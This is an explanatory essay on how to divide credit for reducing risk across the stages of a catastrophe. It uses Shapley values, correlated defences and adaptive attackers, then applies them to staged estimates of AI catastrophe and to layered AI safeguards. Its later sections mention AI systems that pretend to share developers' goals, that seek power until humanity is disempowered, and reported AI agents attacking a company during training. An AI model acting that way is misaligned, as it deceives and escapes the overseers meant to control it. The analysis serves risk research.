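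In 2013 the three researchers proposed that people also consider how important a player seemed before anyone acted. If so, a laboratory guard whose job is obviously essential might be blamed more for a catastrophe than someone whose role looked minor, even if both failures turned out to be necessary. These experiments are evidence about how people assign responsibility, which matters to anyone designing a prize that the winners will accept, but they can't show that each stage is really responsible for a third of an extinction.

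### The case against shares

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when causes interact, the outcome can't be divided into a separate share for each. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who built more of the wall. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to divide traits between genes and environment, and he argued that the usual statistics describe how a trait varies in one population under one range of conditions. Each of the two chicken farmers, for example, can measure variation correctly and still reach a conclusion that fails on the other's farm.

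The statistician Oscar Kempthorne similarly argued in 1978 that dividing up causality is meaningless when several forces act together. Levine (2006) agrees in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* and adds that a large attributable fraction may reflect only a broad definition of the risk factor. For example, treating "being over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer would give it a fraction of almost 100% without explaining the disease.

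Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, shows mathematically how far this argument goes. The paper considers two causes, the first of which may influence the second, and separates what each would do alone from what they produce jointly. It then sets out four requirements for a rule that divides their combined effect:

- If outcomes are added together or rescaled, the credit for them changes in the same way.
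- A cause that has no effect gets no credit.
- A cause that always helps never gets negative credit.
- The rule treats setting off a later cause and preventing one consistently.

Weitze proves that a rule meets all four requirements if and only if it gives each cause its own separate effect plus some share, from none to all, of each jointly produced effect. The requirements exclude *last-touch attribution*, which advertisers use to credit a sale to the last advertisement a customer saw, because it can credit an advertisement that had no effect. They allow the Shapley value but also infinitely many other rules, so Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest credit each cause could get, which the paper calls *attribution bounds*.

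The bounds can be applied to the examples so far, assuming that asbestos work doesn't itself lead people to smoke:

| Two causes | Range for the first | Range for the second | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two necessary stages that both occurred | 0–100% | 0–100% | 100% |
| Asbestos and smoking, Hammond's data | 8–80% | 19–90% | 98% |
| Asbestos and smoking, pooled studies | 19–28% | 61–69% | 89% |
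| Interventions A and B | 0.15–0.20 points | 0.20–0.25 points | 0.40 points |

When two stages are both necessary, neither causes any of the catastrophe alone, so the whole catastrophe is a joint effect and every possible division of it meets Weitze's requirements. The Shapley value is an equal split because of its symmetry axiom. That is a sensible convention when there's no reason to favour either stage, but Lewontin is right that no measurement could confirm it.

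His objection is much weaker in the case of A and B, since each lowers the risk by a known amount without the other. Only the 0.05 points by which their effects overlap are ambiguous. Any acceptable rule gives A between 0.15 and 0.20 points, so most of its credit doesn't depend on which of these rules is used. Similarly, in the pooled asbestos studies, any acceptable rule gives smoking at least twice as much credit as asbestos.

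### What a division is good for

A convention can still be useful, especially when several parties have to share one bill. Erren and Morfeld recommend average attributable fractions for dividing responsibility for excess cases of disease, because these always add up to the right total. Weitze thinks attribution is best suited to communication, for example when a researcher doesn't yet know what decision readers will face. He recommends solving the decision problem directly whenever possible.

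Dividing the total is much less useful for choosing what to prevent. Saracci and Vineis warn against ranking preventable causes by their attributable fractions, since the fractions don't show whether anyone can remove a cause or what that would cost. Levine wants researchers to name the intervention they have in mind. Reducing obesity through better diets and exercise would affect death rates very differently from reducing it through liposuction, even if both removed the same amount of excess weight.

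The two uses give very different figures for oral cancer in Taiwan. Lee and Wu estimate that 19.7% of men's deaths from it are due to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two together and 34.7% to neither. If the government wanted sellers to pay for the harm, it could split the joint deaths equally, charging tobacco sellers for about 33% of the total and betel sellers for about 32%. But if every chewer stopped and nothing else changed, deaths would fall by 45.6%, because the deaths that required both habits would also be prevented.

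## What changes when the stages are not independent?

The formula p = c × g × e still works when the stages depend on one another, because g and e are conditional on the earlier stages. If an analyst instead estimates how often each defence fails in general and multiplies those averages, the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile, perhaps because a war has ended most cooperation between governments. In a fragile world, each of the three defences (prevention, response and resilience) fails with probability 0.8. In a safer world, each fails with probability 0.1. Within either world the failures are independent. The average probability that a given defence fails is

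0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Multiplying three of these averages gives a risk of about 0.5%. But extinction requires all three defences to fail in the same world, so the true risk is

0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0512 + 0.0009 = 0.0521, or about 5.2%.

The conditional stage probabilities give the same answer:

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Chance that the world is fragile, once the stage has occurred |
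|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe strikes | 0.17 | 47% |
| It becomes global | 0.43 | 88% |
| It causes extinction | 0.71 | 98% |

The probability of each stage, given that the earlier ones have occurred, rises along the chain even though every defence is equally strong. This is because each stage that occurs is further evidence that the world is fragile, and in a fragile world the next defence will probably fail too.

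### Interventions that work only in some worlds

An intervention on the first stage might work only in safer worlds or only in fragile ones. The table compares halving the chance of a catastrophe in the safer world, the fragile world, or both. The fourth column shows the reduction in risk a planner would expect from the rule for independent stages, which multiplies the relative cut by the total risk.

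| Where it halves the first stage | New value of c (from 0.17) | Relative cut | Expected fall in total risk | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer world only | 0.125 | 26% | 1.38 points | 0.045 points |
| Fragile world only | 0.13 | 24% | 1.23 points | 2.56 points |
| Both worlds | 0.085 | 50% | 2.605 points | 2.605 points |

The intervention that works only in the safer world prevents slightly more catastrophes than the one that works only in the fragile world, but it reduces extinction risk by less than a fiftieth as much. This is because a catastrophe in the safer world has a 1% chance of getting past the two remaining defences, compared with 64% in the fragile world. A laboratory safety standard that only well-governed countries adopt could therefore make catastrophes much rarer but hardly change the risk of extinction.

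The planner's estimate is wrong because it holds g and e fixed. After the intervention in the safer world, a larger share of the remaining catastrophes happen in the fragile world, so g rises from 0.43 to 0.55 even though nobody has weakened the response. This could not happen in the running example, where by assumption A, B and C each leave the other stage probabilities unchanged.

### Shared causes

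A planner could also reduce the probability that the world is fragile. Halving it from 10% to 5% lowers the total risk from 5.21% to 2.655%, a fall of about 2.56 points. Halving the probability of one stage in the fragile world lowers the total risk by almost exactly the same amount.

This intervention affects all three stages, lowering c from 0.17 to 0.135, g from 0.43 to 0.31 and e from 0.71 to 0.64. An analyst who multiplied average failure rates would calculate that the probability of catastrophe falls by only 0.25 percentage points, a tenth of the true figure.

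Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such shared causes *underlying risk factors*. A regional war may never threaten extinction directly, but it can damage the international cooperation that many defences need. One catastrophe can also weaken the defences against the next. They cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Terrorists had attacked another airport, and the planes rerouted from it left the crowded airport unable to use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Gradual changes can have similar effects. For example, growing economic interdependence can make it harder for survivors to manage alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar does more good spent on these factors or on specific risks.

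Fragility isn't strictly necessary for extinction, which can also happen in a safer world. Rules that divide responsibility among necessary stages, such as an equal split that gives each stage a third, therefore assign none to fragility, even though ruling it out would reduce the risk from 5.21% to 0.1%.

The rules work better for interventions, because applying them then requires only the risk with and without each intervention. If one team halves the chance of fragility and another halves the first stage's probability in both worlds, together they reduce the risk by 3.88 points.

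| Team | First-in value | Last-in value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of fragility | 2.555 | 1.278 | 1.916 |
| Halves the first stage | 2.605 | 1.328 | 1.966 |

The fragility team gets nearly as much credit as the other team under every rule.

### Defences that fail together

A common-cause failure needs both a shared cause and a mechanism that links the components, according to Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that such failures can be a major cause of breakdown in highly redundant systems, and gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example.

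Defences can also fail together without any single breakdown, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) describes Littlewood and Miller's model of this, in which each design method has a probability of failing on each input. The chance that two methods both fail on a random input is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure probabilities across inputs, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same inputs.

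For example, suppose half of all viruses spread quickly and half spread slowly. Two detection methods each miss 20% of viruses on average, and among viruses of the same speed their failures are unrelated. If both methods miss 30% of the fast viruses and 10% of the slow ones, 5% of all viruses escape both, compared with 4% if their failures were unrelated overall. If one method instead misses 10% of the fast viruses and 30% of the slow ones, only 3% escape both. A pair of methods with opposite weaknesses can therefore do better than an independent pair.

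In their example of ten AI safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time, Dung and Mai compared independent failures with failures in exactly the same circumstances. Assume that disaster is certain if every technique fails. The Shapley value barely differs between the two situations, although the remaining risk differs by a factor of a billion:

| | Chance that all ten fail | Shapley value of each | Total log reduction |
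|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10 billion | 0.10 | 23.0 |
| Identical failures | 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 2.3 |

The Shapley value divides the risk removed, which is nearly 100% when the techniques fail independently and 90% when they always fail together. Someone deciding what to add next needs to look at the risk that remains. If the ten existing techniques always fail together, an eleventh that fails in the same circumstances adds nothing. A less reliable technique that fails half the time, but independently of the others, would cut the remaining risk from 10% to 5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour techniques with different weaknesses over more reliable techniques with familiar ones.

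Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a system learning early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or AI capabilities advancing in sudden jumps. They conclude that techniques which fit easily into current training methods have almost all the same weaknesses, partly because they rely on the same training process. Some very different designs avoid many of those weaknesses but would probably cost more or produce less capable systems, so companies have less reason to use them.

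Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They identify conditions that might defeat several techniques but don't estimate how often that would happen. Two techniques that share a weakness in theory can still fail on different occasions.

Tests of AI systems on ordinary tasks provide some evidence of shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined several versions of a program written by AI coding agents, and found that two or more versions failed on the same input more often than their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. This happened even when different agents had written the versions in different programming languages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings that language models choose the same wrong answers more often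 than chance would predict, even when they come from different companies. Counting companies can therefore overstate how many independent checks a system has. But these studies measured errors in code and answers, so they don't show how often safety techniques would fail together in a catastrophe.

### More than one route

A fault tree can represent a shared cause as a basic event of its own. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, use the example of a sealed container that can fail in two ways:

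- A common cause disables the seals and the contamination tape also fails. The probability is about 1 in a million.
- A metal-to-metal seal, a plug and at least two of three compression seals fail independently. The probability is about 3 in a trillion.

The tree has four minimal cut sets. One consists of the common cause and the tape. Each of the other three contains the metal seal, the plug and a different pair of compression seals. The metal seal appears in three of the four sets but isn't necessary for the container to fail. Halving its failure probability would lower the risk by only 1.5 in a trillion, while halving the tape's would lower the risk by 1 in 2 million, over 300,000 times as much. The number of sets that contain a component is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

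The same thing happens when a catastrophe has two possible sources. Go back to the running example and suppose that its first stage, with a probability of 0.5, can occur through either a laboratory escape (probability 0.2) or a deliberate release (probability 0.375). If the two are independent, at least one occurs with probability

1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

The total risk is still 1%, but there are now two minimal cut sets. Each contains one source and the two later stages, "it becomes global" and "it causes extinction". The later stages are still necessary, so halving the probability of either halves the total risk, but halving the chance of a laboratory escape removes only 0.125 percentage points.

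If both sources occur and everyone dies, neither source is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough. The two later stages are still but-for causes. The Shapley value gives each source a twelfth of the responsibility and each later stage five twelfths. Together the two sources get a sixth, half of what the first stage got in the original three-stage chain.

Alternative routes also reverse the earlier pattern for first-in and last-in values. Here are the values for blocking each source completely:

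| | First-in value | Last-in value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block laboratory escapes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Block deliberate releases | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Blocking both sources removes the full 1 point. The last-in values now add up to more than this total, and the first-in values to less, because the two blocks are complements. Closing one route does more good once the other is closed, since nobody can then die by the other one instead.

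The best next project can therefore depend on what has already been done. Suppose a funder could either block laboratory escapes or cut the second stage's probability by 30%, at the same cost. If nothing else has been done, the cut is better, because it removes 0.30 percentage points of risk and blocking escapes removes 0.25. Once someone has blocked deliberate releases, the total risk is 0.4%. Blocking escapes would then remove all of it, while the cut would remove 0.12 points.

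### Safeguards that weaken each other

People may work less carefully when they know that another safeguard is in place. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised this concern about proposals to add guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He described three ways in which more guards could produce less security:

- One of the extra guards may be working with the attackers.
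- Each guard may do less because the others seem to have the job covered.
- Managers may feel safer and take on riskier work.

Sagan also compares guards to aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a separate 0.1% chance of a fatal fire. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 1.1% with one engine and 0.21% with two, but it rises to 0.30% with three.

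How much the guards' behaviour matters depends on how their effectiveness is assumed to fall as more are added. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards would achieve nothing. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, five guards stop about 56% of attacks in Sagan's model and 92% in Bunn's.

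Bunn added that more guards could make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, which limits what one traitor can do. Bunn knew of no public data that would answer the question and proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers.

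Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the three problems. Adding guards backfired when managers couldn't supervise the larger force and attackers recruited insiders. Guards who relied on one another wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, but didn't cause a backfire without that problem. When managers responded to better security by taking on more risky work, both the number of guards and the amount of risky work rose, while security stayed near its target. The results depend on invented relationships between the variables, so they show what could happen under those assumptions but not how common it is.

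The same kind of compensation can occur between the stages of a catastrophe. Intervention A lowers the first stage's probability from 0.5 to 0.4. If governments respond by neglecting refuges and the last stage's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.0625, the total risk returns to 1%. An increase of 1.25 percentage points at the last stage cancels a 10-point cut at the first, because the cut divides the total risk by 1.25 and the increase multiplies it by 1.25. Counterfactual impact, properly calculated, includes this response, so A's impact is zero if no other intervention is in place.

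### Attackers who choose their route

Unlike an accident, an attacker can look for weak defences. Bunn points out that intelligent people may think of an attack that the designers of a security system missed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone trying to kill everyone could anticipate survival plans and respond to them. A refuge that protects people from a virus may therefore protect them much less from an enemy who is looking for refuges.

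Suppose attackers can smuggle a weapon through a seaport, with a 1% chance of success, or an airport, with a 0.8% chance. They know these figures and choose the route more likely to succeed.

| Defences improved | Chance through the seaport | Chance through the airport | Attackers' best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Seaport | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Airport | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
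| Both | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Halving the seaport risk reduces the attackers' chance of success by only 0.2 points, because they switch to the airport. Improving the airport alone achieves nothing. But once the seaport is better defended, improving the airport reduces that chance by another 0.3 points. A funder who evaluated the airport project by itself would reject it, even though the best plan may include both.

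Attackers can't avoid a strong defence in this way if it protects a necessary stage that all routes share, but they may still be able to choose when to strike. Suppose the world in the earlier example is fragile 10% of the time, and an attacker can recognise those periods and wait for one. The attacker's chance of getting past all three defences is then 0.8³, or 51%, compared with 5.2% for someone who strikes at a random time. Halving the time the world is fragile would roughly halve the risk from accidents but might only make a patient attacker wait longer.

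### Which results still hold

If extinction requires every stage, each stage is still a but-for cause of extinction when extinction occurs, however closely the stages are linked. Shapley values still add up to the total risk removed, and marginal risk reduction is still the difference between the risk with and without an intervention.

The halving rule and log reduction also hold when an intervention cuts the probability of a necessary stage by the same fraction in every possible world. The total probability of catastrophe then falls by that fraction, even if the stages share a cause. Neither rule works when an intervention is judged only by its effect on a stage's average probability.

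The three rules no longer have to agree on how to rank projects with equal costs, even on a single chain. Return to the world with a 10% chance of fragility, and consider three projects:

- P halves the first stage's probability, but only in a fragile world.
- Q cuts the last stage's probability by 40% in both worlds.
- R lowers the chance of fragility from 10% to 0.5%.

| Already in place | Removed by adding P | Removed by adding Q |
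|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.56 points | 2.08 points |
| R | 0.128 points | 0.142 points |
| R and the other project | 0.077 points | 0.091 points |

P has the higher first-in value and the higher Shapley value, but Q has the higher last-in value. P works only in a fragile world, and R makes fragility rare, so P adds little once R is in place. A funder who knows that R is in place should therefore choose Q, even though P has the higher Shapley value.

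Planners can handle this dependence by calculating the risk separately for each possible world and then averaging. The difficult part is estimating how likely each world is. In this example, if the chance of fragility is 5% instead of 10%, the total risk falls by about 2.6 percentage points. If all three stage probabilities in the safer world are 0.15 instead of 0.1, it rises by only 0.2 points. Evidence about fragility is much more useful than equally precise evidence about how well the defences work in a safer world.

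## What do the rules imply for a staged path to AI catastrophe?

Researchers have divided some AI risks into stages and estimated a probability for each one, so we can try the rules on numbers that weren't chosen to illustrate them. An early example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report is about the risk from AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of how power over people would help them. It sets out six premises that, if all true, would mean an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be) by 2070.

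Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last three columns of the table are in percentage points of total risk.

| Premise | Probability | Equal share of the risk | Removed by halving the probability | Removed by cutting it ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.79 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.64 |
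| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 1.28 |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.79 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 1.28 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.54 |

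The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not change the six original figures. They are therefore one careful person's estimates from 2021, and the calculations here use them only as an example.

A project that made any one premise false would remove all 5.1 points of risk. Six such projects, one for each premise, could be credited with a total of about 31 points. The Shapley value divides responsibility for the catastrophe equally, so each premise gets a sixth of the risk, or 0.86 points. Both methods give every premise the same credit, so neither helps a funder choose which premise to work on.

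Marginal risk reduction depends on how much a project can lower the probability of its premise. If every project halves a probability, each reduces the total risk by 2.57 percentage points. If every project takes off ten points, work on the two premises at 40% reduces the risk most, and work on the one at 95% reduces it least. But ten points is a quarter of a 40% probability and only about a tenth of a 95% one, so the projects in the last column aren't equally ambitious. For projects that act independently on this chain and cost the same, all three rules favour the largest relative cut in a premise's probability.

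### Which premises can anyone change?

The table doesn't show how far each probability could fall or what lowering it would require. Carlsmith says he isn't addressing which interventions are available, but his reasons for the six figures suggest that some premises would be easier to change than others.

The sixth premise would be false if the AI systems that took power went on to create a good future. Carlsmith gives the premise a 95% probability, and it's hard to see what project would halve that. The second premise could be false if collections of specialised systems could do most useful work without long-range planning, so someone could try to lower its probability by making those systems more competitive. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give some warning before a trillion-dollar one, and better responses to those warnings would lower the probability of the fourth premise.

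One policy may also act on several premises. Carlsmith mentions regulation as a reason developers might avoid risky systems under both the third and fourth premises. If a new law cut each of those probabilities by a tenth, it would leave 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the risk and so remove 0.98 points. An evaluator who counted only the law's effect on the third premise would credit it with 0.51 points.

Two further problems arise because these are premises in an argument, not stages of a recurring accident. The first is that some of the probabilities describe Carlsmith's uncertainty about a fact. The third premise, for example, is about how hard an engineering problem will be. If a study showed that the problem was easy, his estimate would fall, but the danger would have been low all along. Research that made the problem easier would lower the danger itself. Either could produce the same ten-point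 drop in the table.

The other problem is that the forecast ends in 2070. The first premise is that people will be able to build these systems by then, and Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise his numbers. A project that delayed the technology until 2080 would make the first premise false and appear to remove all 5.1 points, but some of that risk would only have moved past 2070. How much disappears depends on what people do with the extra decade.

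### Does multiplying stages make a risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one common error in arguments like this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. An argument with many stages can make almost any event look improbable, because multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small one. His example is forecaster Nate Silver's stage-by-stage estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination.

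*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's first complaint, which is about conditional probabilities. To judge whether Trump would win enough delegates between March and June, a forecaster has to imagine that Trump has already won everything up to March, and then ask what else must be true. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver kept relying on his original view of Trump. He thinks even people who know the rule find it hard to revise their beliefs enough in response to something they are only imagining.

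Another complaint is that people are reluctant to give any stage a high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination in late March. To get close to that with two stages, a forecaster needed about 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for getting through the convention. A forecaster who refuses to use numbers that high can drive the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages, though such numbers can sound reckless to anyone who has read about overconfidence.

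Carlsmith lists both biases. As a partial check, he gives a version of the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The check is weak evidence that the six-premise version is free of bias, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and tried to make the two versions agree. He also replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many things. That last point seems right. The product formula is correct when each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the objection is to the numbers people put into it.

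Higher probabilities would change the value of working on a stage. Suppose Carlsmith should have given the fifth premise 60% instead of 40%, because a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage is handling them badly. The total probability would then rise by half, to 7.7%.

| Project | Removed if premise 5 is at 40% | Removed if premise 5 is at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve any premise | 2.57 points | 3.85 points |
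| Take ten points off premise 3 | 1.28 points | 1.93 points |
| Take ten points off premise 5 | 1.28 points | 1.28 points |

The correction makes work on every premise except the fifth more valuable. Lowering the fifth premise's probability by ten percentage points is worth the same as before, because its value depends only on the other five probabilities.

If Carlsmith's estimates are consistently too low, halving the probability of a premise removes more risk. Adding ten percentage points to each of his first five estimates raises the total from 5% to 12%, so halving one then removes 6 points. The difference matters a great deal to a funder comparing AI with other risks, but less to one who has already chosen AI risk and knows the proportion by which each project would reduce it, because the projects' ranking stays the same. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises give totals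 from about 1% to about 40%, so halving one could remove from half a point to 20 points.

As in the earlier examples, equal shares depend on how finely someone divides the chain. The first premise is the same in Carlsmith's three-premise version, but its share rises from 0.86 points to 1.52. The short version's last premise combines the final three of the long one into a single 20% step. Lowering that step by ten percentage points removes 2.28 points of risk, more than the same cut to any of the premises it replaced. Halving the first premise's probability removes 2.57 points in the long version and 2.28 in the short one, a small difference due only to his rounding.

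### When several things have to go right

A different objection is that Carlsmith's premises aren't all necessary. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks most possible outcomes end in ruin and survival requires a careful path between them, though some people had assumed he held the reverse view. In his view, ruin follows if any one of several things goes wrong, including the technical work of alignment, the way the organisation in charge handles the system, and the strategy for using AGI to prevent a global disaster.

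To see how this changes the value of an intervention, take an invented example with three such conditions, each with an independent 40% chance of going right. The chance of survival is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the chance of ruin is 93.6%. Now suppose three projects could each raise one condition's chance from 40% to 80%.

| | Fall in risk |
|---|---|
| Each project's first-in value | 6.4 points |
| Each project's Shapley value | 14.9 points |
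| Each project's last-in value | 25.6 points |
| All three projects together | 44.8 points |

The projects are complements, so each one lowers the risk four times as much once the other two are in place. Even a project that guaranteed its condition would lower the risk by only 9.6 points if nobody worked on the others. In Carlsmith's chain, by contrast, making a single premise false removes the entire risk. A funder who accepts Soares's picture should evaluate whole programmes, because each project will seem to achieve too little when judged alone.

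One reply is that Soares's argument has the same weakness as a long chain of premises, because it also multiplies probabilities, in his case to reach a small chance of survival. If forecasters find it hard to imagine that earlier stages have already happened, they will also find it hard to imagine a world in which the first condition has been met. A world that has solved alignment may well have more competent organisations than ours. If the second and third conditions then have chances of 70% and 80%, the chance of survival rises from 6.4% to 22.4%. The risk is then 77.6%, which is still very high but well short of 90%.

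Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. He calls his figures lower bounds, because AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. For example, people might build them out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. If he learned that one of the premises was false, he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century. So he and Soares disagree mainly about how much of the danger comes from cases where at least one premise is false.

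Even a small amount of risk from routes that skip a premise can make halving some premises' probabilities more valuable than halving others. Suppose systems that people build without strong incentives add 2 points of risk. Halving the probability of the second premise would still remove 2.57 points, but none of the extra risk. Those systems would still have to disempower humanity, so halving the probability of the fifth premise would also remove half of the extra risk, for a total of 3.57 points. Defences at the stages that most routes share are therefore worth more than the original chain implies.

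### Models that count the steps of an attack

More recent work quantifies narrower risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe risk as the product of how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it then does. They first applied the method to cybercrime, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for nine kinds of attack.

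Each cyber model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided an attack into steps from a standard industry list, including only those where failure would make the whole attack fail. They treated each step's probability as conditional on the step before. An attack is therefore a chain of necessary stages, like those in the running example. For one of the nine models, nine security experts estimated the numbers, discussed them and estimated again. For the other eight, the team used a language model to play several experts.

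The main result is expected damage in dollars per year, with and without AI. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Where they could compare human experts with simulated ones, the humans sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large.

They also use the Shapley value, to work out how much of the change in harm comes from each factor. They apply it to the logarithm of the risk. Because the four factors multiply, a factor's share is then simply

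log(value with AI ÷ value without AI).

This is log reduction with the sign reversed, so it needs no averaging over orders. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised the chance of success by half, raised the damage by a fifth and left the number of attempts unchanged, the total would be 3.6 times as large. The shares would be 54% for attackers, 32% for success and 14% for damage. In the actual models, the largest factor varied, but it was never the number of attempts.

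The team's percentages need careful reading when AI lowers one of the factors, as it does in several of the models. The team scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If one factor doubled and another halved, the risk would stay the same, but the shares would be 50% and −50%.

The cyber models divide up the harm that AI adds, not the protection that safeguards provide. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's capabilities, so they don't estimate the value of limiting it. They could still help someone choose a safeguard. In the invented example, a measure that cancelled AI's effect on the number of attackers would halve the risk, while one that cancelled its effect on the chance of success would cut the risk by a third. Estimates of what each measure would cost would have to come from another source.

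Murray and colleagues hope that step-by-step models will reveal *bottlenecks*, where defenders should concentrate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that a bottleneck might be a step at which attackers without AI very rarely succeed. If AI raises the probability of success at such a step from 1% to 10%, the total risk rises tenfold. If attackers already succeed at a step 85% of the time, improving that step can raise the total risk by at most about 18%. The team doesn't ask its experts about steps like this.

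The same methodology doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that was likely to work. A safeguard that cut the chance of success by 20% might therefore also discourage 10% of attackers. Together these effects would reduce the risk by 28%, but the methodology would give a reduction of only 20%.

Other models of AI risk produce different quantities. Murray and colleagues describe one that measures how much AI lowers the cost of each expensive step of an attack, and another that sorts probabilities into broad bands. A third combines evidence about threats and about how well safeguards work into a single estimate of the risk. The difference between the third kind's estimates with and without a safeguard would be the safeguard's marginal risk reduction.

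### Layers of safeguards in practice

AI developers mostly describe their safeguards as layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers are combining protections during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the 2026 edition illustrates this with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each slice has holes that the next slice can cover. The 2026 report concludes that layered safeguards will be necessary, together with measures that make society more resilient, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. This conclusion applies to the layers as a group and does not establish the value of any single layer.

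OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the part of AI training in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks, after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. The guidelines don't cover later use of the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. These three protections fit the chain model well, because serious harm during training requires a model to attempt something it shouldn't, get past its containment and do the damage before anyone notices.

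In the same statement, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has to show that all the protections together leave the remaining risk low enough, but it doesn't have to show how much of the safety came from containment. OpenAI also admitted that it's difficult to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

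OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes the same approach. It groups the company's protections into four layers and assesses whether they are sufficient together at each stage of development. During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access.

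Marginal risk reduction explains why this makes sense. Suppose a model would attempt something dangerous in 50% of training runs before alignment work and in 5% afterwards. Halving the sandbox's failure rate halves the risk in both cases, but it removes ten times as much risk before the alignment work as after it.

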